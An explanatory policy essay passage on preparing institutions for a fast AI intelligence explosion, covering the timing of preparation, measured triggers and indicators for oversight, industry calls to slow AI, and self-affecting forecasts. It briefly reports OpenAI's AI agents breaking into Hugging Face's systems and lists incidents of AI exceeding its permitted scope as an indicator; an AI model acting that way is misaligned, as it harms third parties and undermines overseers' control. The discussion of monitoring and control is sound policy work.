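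MacAskill and Moorhouse devote much of the paper to the objection that making AI safe is the only problem worth working on now. According to this objection, if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is hostile, other preparations will make no difference, and if it does what people intend, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today may save little time if AI will soon search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology.

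They think relying on later AI for help fails where the trouble comes first. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company, and would then also control the more capable AI that came later. Other tasks have long delays that AI may not shorten much. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, officials serve fixed terms, and people who will have to make decisions during an intelligence explosion need time to learn the background. Governments also need to change their purchasing and secrecy rules beforehand, or civil servants won't be able to use the AI advice when it arrives.

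Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to share power and wealth if they win the race. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once a country has won, it gains nothing by making the promise. It would also have a reason to break a promise it had already made, so the agreement would need to be enforceable. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very hard, though they hope AI can help.

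MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. A $1 billion programme that would prevent $100 billion in damage is worth paying for if the chance of needing it is above 1 percent, so a precise date isn't necessary. But this calculation assumes that the programme would work, and people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that would help in many situations, such as keeping officials better informed.

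### The cost of a false date

Cheap preparations can be worthwhile even if the forecast behind them is wrong, but expensive ones may not be. If a country spends $10 billion on power stations for an AI boom that arrives ten years late, interest at 5 percent adds $6.3 billion to the cost while they stand idle. If the country stops training doctors because it expects machines to replace them, and the machines don't come, it will need about ten years to train the doctors it lacks.

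Lawmakers can also write rules too early. Detailed requirements for today's AI may cover a design that companies abandon before the predicted date, or make it harder to try a safer one. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to influence space law now because countries may reach a major agreement by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Any mistakes in a new agreement could also last for decades.

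Forecasters also lose credibility when their dates prove false. Suppose an official thinks a forecasting method is as likely to be sound as worthless. If it is sound, the predicted event had a 90 percent chance of happening by the date, and if it is worthless, the chance was 10 percent. When the date passes without the event, the official should lower her confidence that the method is sound from 50 to 10 percent. She can reasonably apply that lower confidence to the next warning if it uses the same method. But she may also dismiss warnings based on different evidence, for example by citing the failed population forecast for November 2026 as a reason to ignore a measured acceleration in AI research.

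### Which work to do first

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord considered when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind was more dangerous, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

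Ord also gave reasons to do other work early. Correcting a wrong course saves more effort the sooner it happens. A person who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and an organisation that recruits early gives its recruits more time to recruit others. He thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many stages that have to happen one after another. He was least sure how much this last reason mattered, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

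Ord concluded that people should first build up general resources, such as money, skills and political influence, and leave most specific work for later. This conclusion depends on how much time remains. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, then 26 years away. Money invested at 3 percent a year more than doubles in 26 years but grows by only 19 percent in six, the time left until Metaculus's date of October 2032. Ord's advice still holds for someone who accepts the 2040 date, but anyone who accepts the Metaculus date should already be doing much of the specific work.

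Nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging distant threats, is also a weaker reason for delay on a curve with a singular date. Ord assumed that a threat becomes clearer as it approaches. In Li and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so a planner who waits loses time without gaining relative precision.

### Calendar dates and measured triggers

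A government could require AI companies to admit outside auditors from 2029, or from the moment a measurement passes a threshold. A calendar date lets companies plan, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a date taken from a growth curve may soon need revising. Roodman's moved by 16 years when 19 more years of data were added. With a threshold, the government doesn't need to forecast when it will be passed. Li and colleagues similarly write that plans based on their model should follow the current doubling time instead of the calendar.

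Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them when evidence appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such an agreement, each small advance may look unremarkable, and people may never agree that the explosion has begun. While the threshold is far away, such a rule requires little beyond measurement.

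The table lists indicators that governments could use. Most come from Chan and colleagues, and Ord proposed in his 2026 paper that leading AI companies report their generation times.

| Indicator | What it helps to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of software efficiency | Acceleration, and how much time a response has | Different tests may give different doubling times |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How close full automation is | Research speed does not rise in proportion to it |
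| Generation time for training new models | Whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter | Faster loops may run inside the slow one |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | Whether r is above 1 | Companies treat the figures as secret |
| Incidents in which AI exceeds its permitted scope | Whether people still control the systems | Companies may miss or hide incidents |
| Growth of output and productivity | Effects on the whole economy | Likely to come too late for rules on AI research |

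The list omits METR's time horizon because Ord thinks it is probably the wrong measure for this purpose, since it can become infinite while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

Companies hold most of the necessary data. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They want companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors, and suggest that governments consider placing inspectors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

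Triggers can also cause false alarms. If a test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding acceleration and a government repeats it independently every year, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is 40 percent. The government could demand stronger evidence, but gathering it takes time the government may not have. Even a law already in force that needs only one month to activate would narrowly miss the 95 percent standard if officials waited for the nine doublings in Li and colleagues' example.

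A sensible compromise is to respond to early signs with light measures and require stronger evidence for burdensome ones. Reporting could begin when AI does a tenth of a company's research, because a false alarm at that stage would only create some paperwork. Inspections could begin when AI does half, and limits on new training only when progress has clearly accelerated and officials have already prepared the legal powers.

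### Proposals to slow AI development

Institutions can also gain time by slowing the change itself. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

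The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes it as a request to prepare ways of coordinating later; it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the statement says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace across all the leading companies. The American government had already shown that it could hold back individual products. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

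The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar view among the companies' leaders. If five companies advance equally fast and one stops, the most advanced AI keeps improving at almost the same speed, and the company that stopped loses customers. All five might prefer a joint slowdown, but each has a reason to continue if it can't check whether the others are slowing down too.

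A company can still pause briefly on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) lists the essay's three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

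The effect on the curve depends greatly on how AI is slowed. In Chan and colleagues' central case, halving the speed of research throughout would move the singular date from month 19 to month 38, but progress would be just as concentrated before it. Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If such a limit made every doubling take at least three months, nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. Institutions would gain most at the ninth doubling, which would take three months instead of 16 days.

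Such a limit must cover chip purchases as well as training, because companies that kept buying chips during a pause in training could advance very quickly once it ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same reasoning to suggest speeding up research on algorithms now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the work. That would lower the peak rate of change but make the change start sooner, which is worse overall for institutions that need the time beforehand.

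Slower progress also doesn't guarantee better control. Li and colleagues construct a case in which companies move more and more of their AI workforce from improving AI to other work, including oversight. This removes the singularity, but oversight still keeps falling further behind.

Governments and companies have objected to a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry doesn't need one and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). His example shows that a company can act on a danger it finds in its own product, but not that it would give up a lead to protect others from a danger that all the companies create.

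President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (September 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China to create a channel for reporting incidents. The channel may build trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

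There are good reasons to be cautious about strong powers to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to hold back every company except one it favours, and that delay postpones benefits such as new medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rules without international agreement may simply help the countries that ignore them. These objections are strongest against limits imposed now because of a fitted date, and much weaker against developing ways to verify a future agreement, which is closer to what the July statement requested.

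### How a forecast can change its own outcome

A forecast about AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect what it predicts, because the people who build and regulate AI may act on it. Investors who believe that transformative AI is ten years away may pay for more chips and researchers and make it arrive sooner, while governments that believe the same forecast may restrict research and delay it.

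Suppose the remaining time depends on the time D that forecasters announce. If investors react most strongly, the wait might be 10 + D/2 years. An announcement of 10 years then leads to a wait of 15, and an announcement of 30 leads to a wait of 25. If governments react most strongly, the wait might be 30 − D/2 years. An announcement of 10 years then leads to a wait of 25, so the response to the alarming forecast makes it wrong. In both cases, only an announcement of 20 years comes true, and a forecaster can find that number only by predicting how people will respond.

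Some published dates are partly plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and the company can hire staff and buy chips to meet it. An outsider who treats this date as independent evidence for a fitted curve may be counting the same belief twice. Early dates can also make governments more afraid of one another. Chan and colleagues warn that a state may preemptively threaten or attack a rival it expects to gain a decisive military advantage from an intelligence explosion.

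A successful warning can look like a mistake. If governments had adopted von Foerster's proposal for population control and growth had then slowed, his date would have been just as wrong as it is now, but the forecast would have been useful. To judge such a warning, we need to know what would have happened without it, and we can't learn that from the failed date alone. Forecasters can make this easier by publishing separate dates for a world that continues as before and one that adopts a particular policy.

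Triggers also change behaviour. If strict rules apply once AI does half of a company's research, a company at 48 percent has a reason to classify some of that work as human. The indicator would then stop rising just below the threshold while research continued to speed up. Outside inspectors and multiple indicators would make this harder, since a company that relabelled its work would still have to hide its shrinking generation times.
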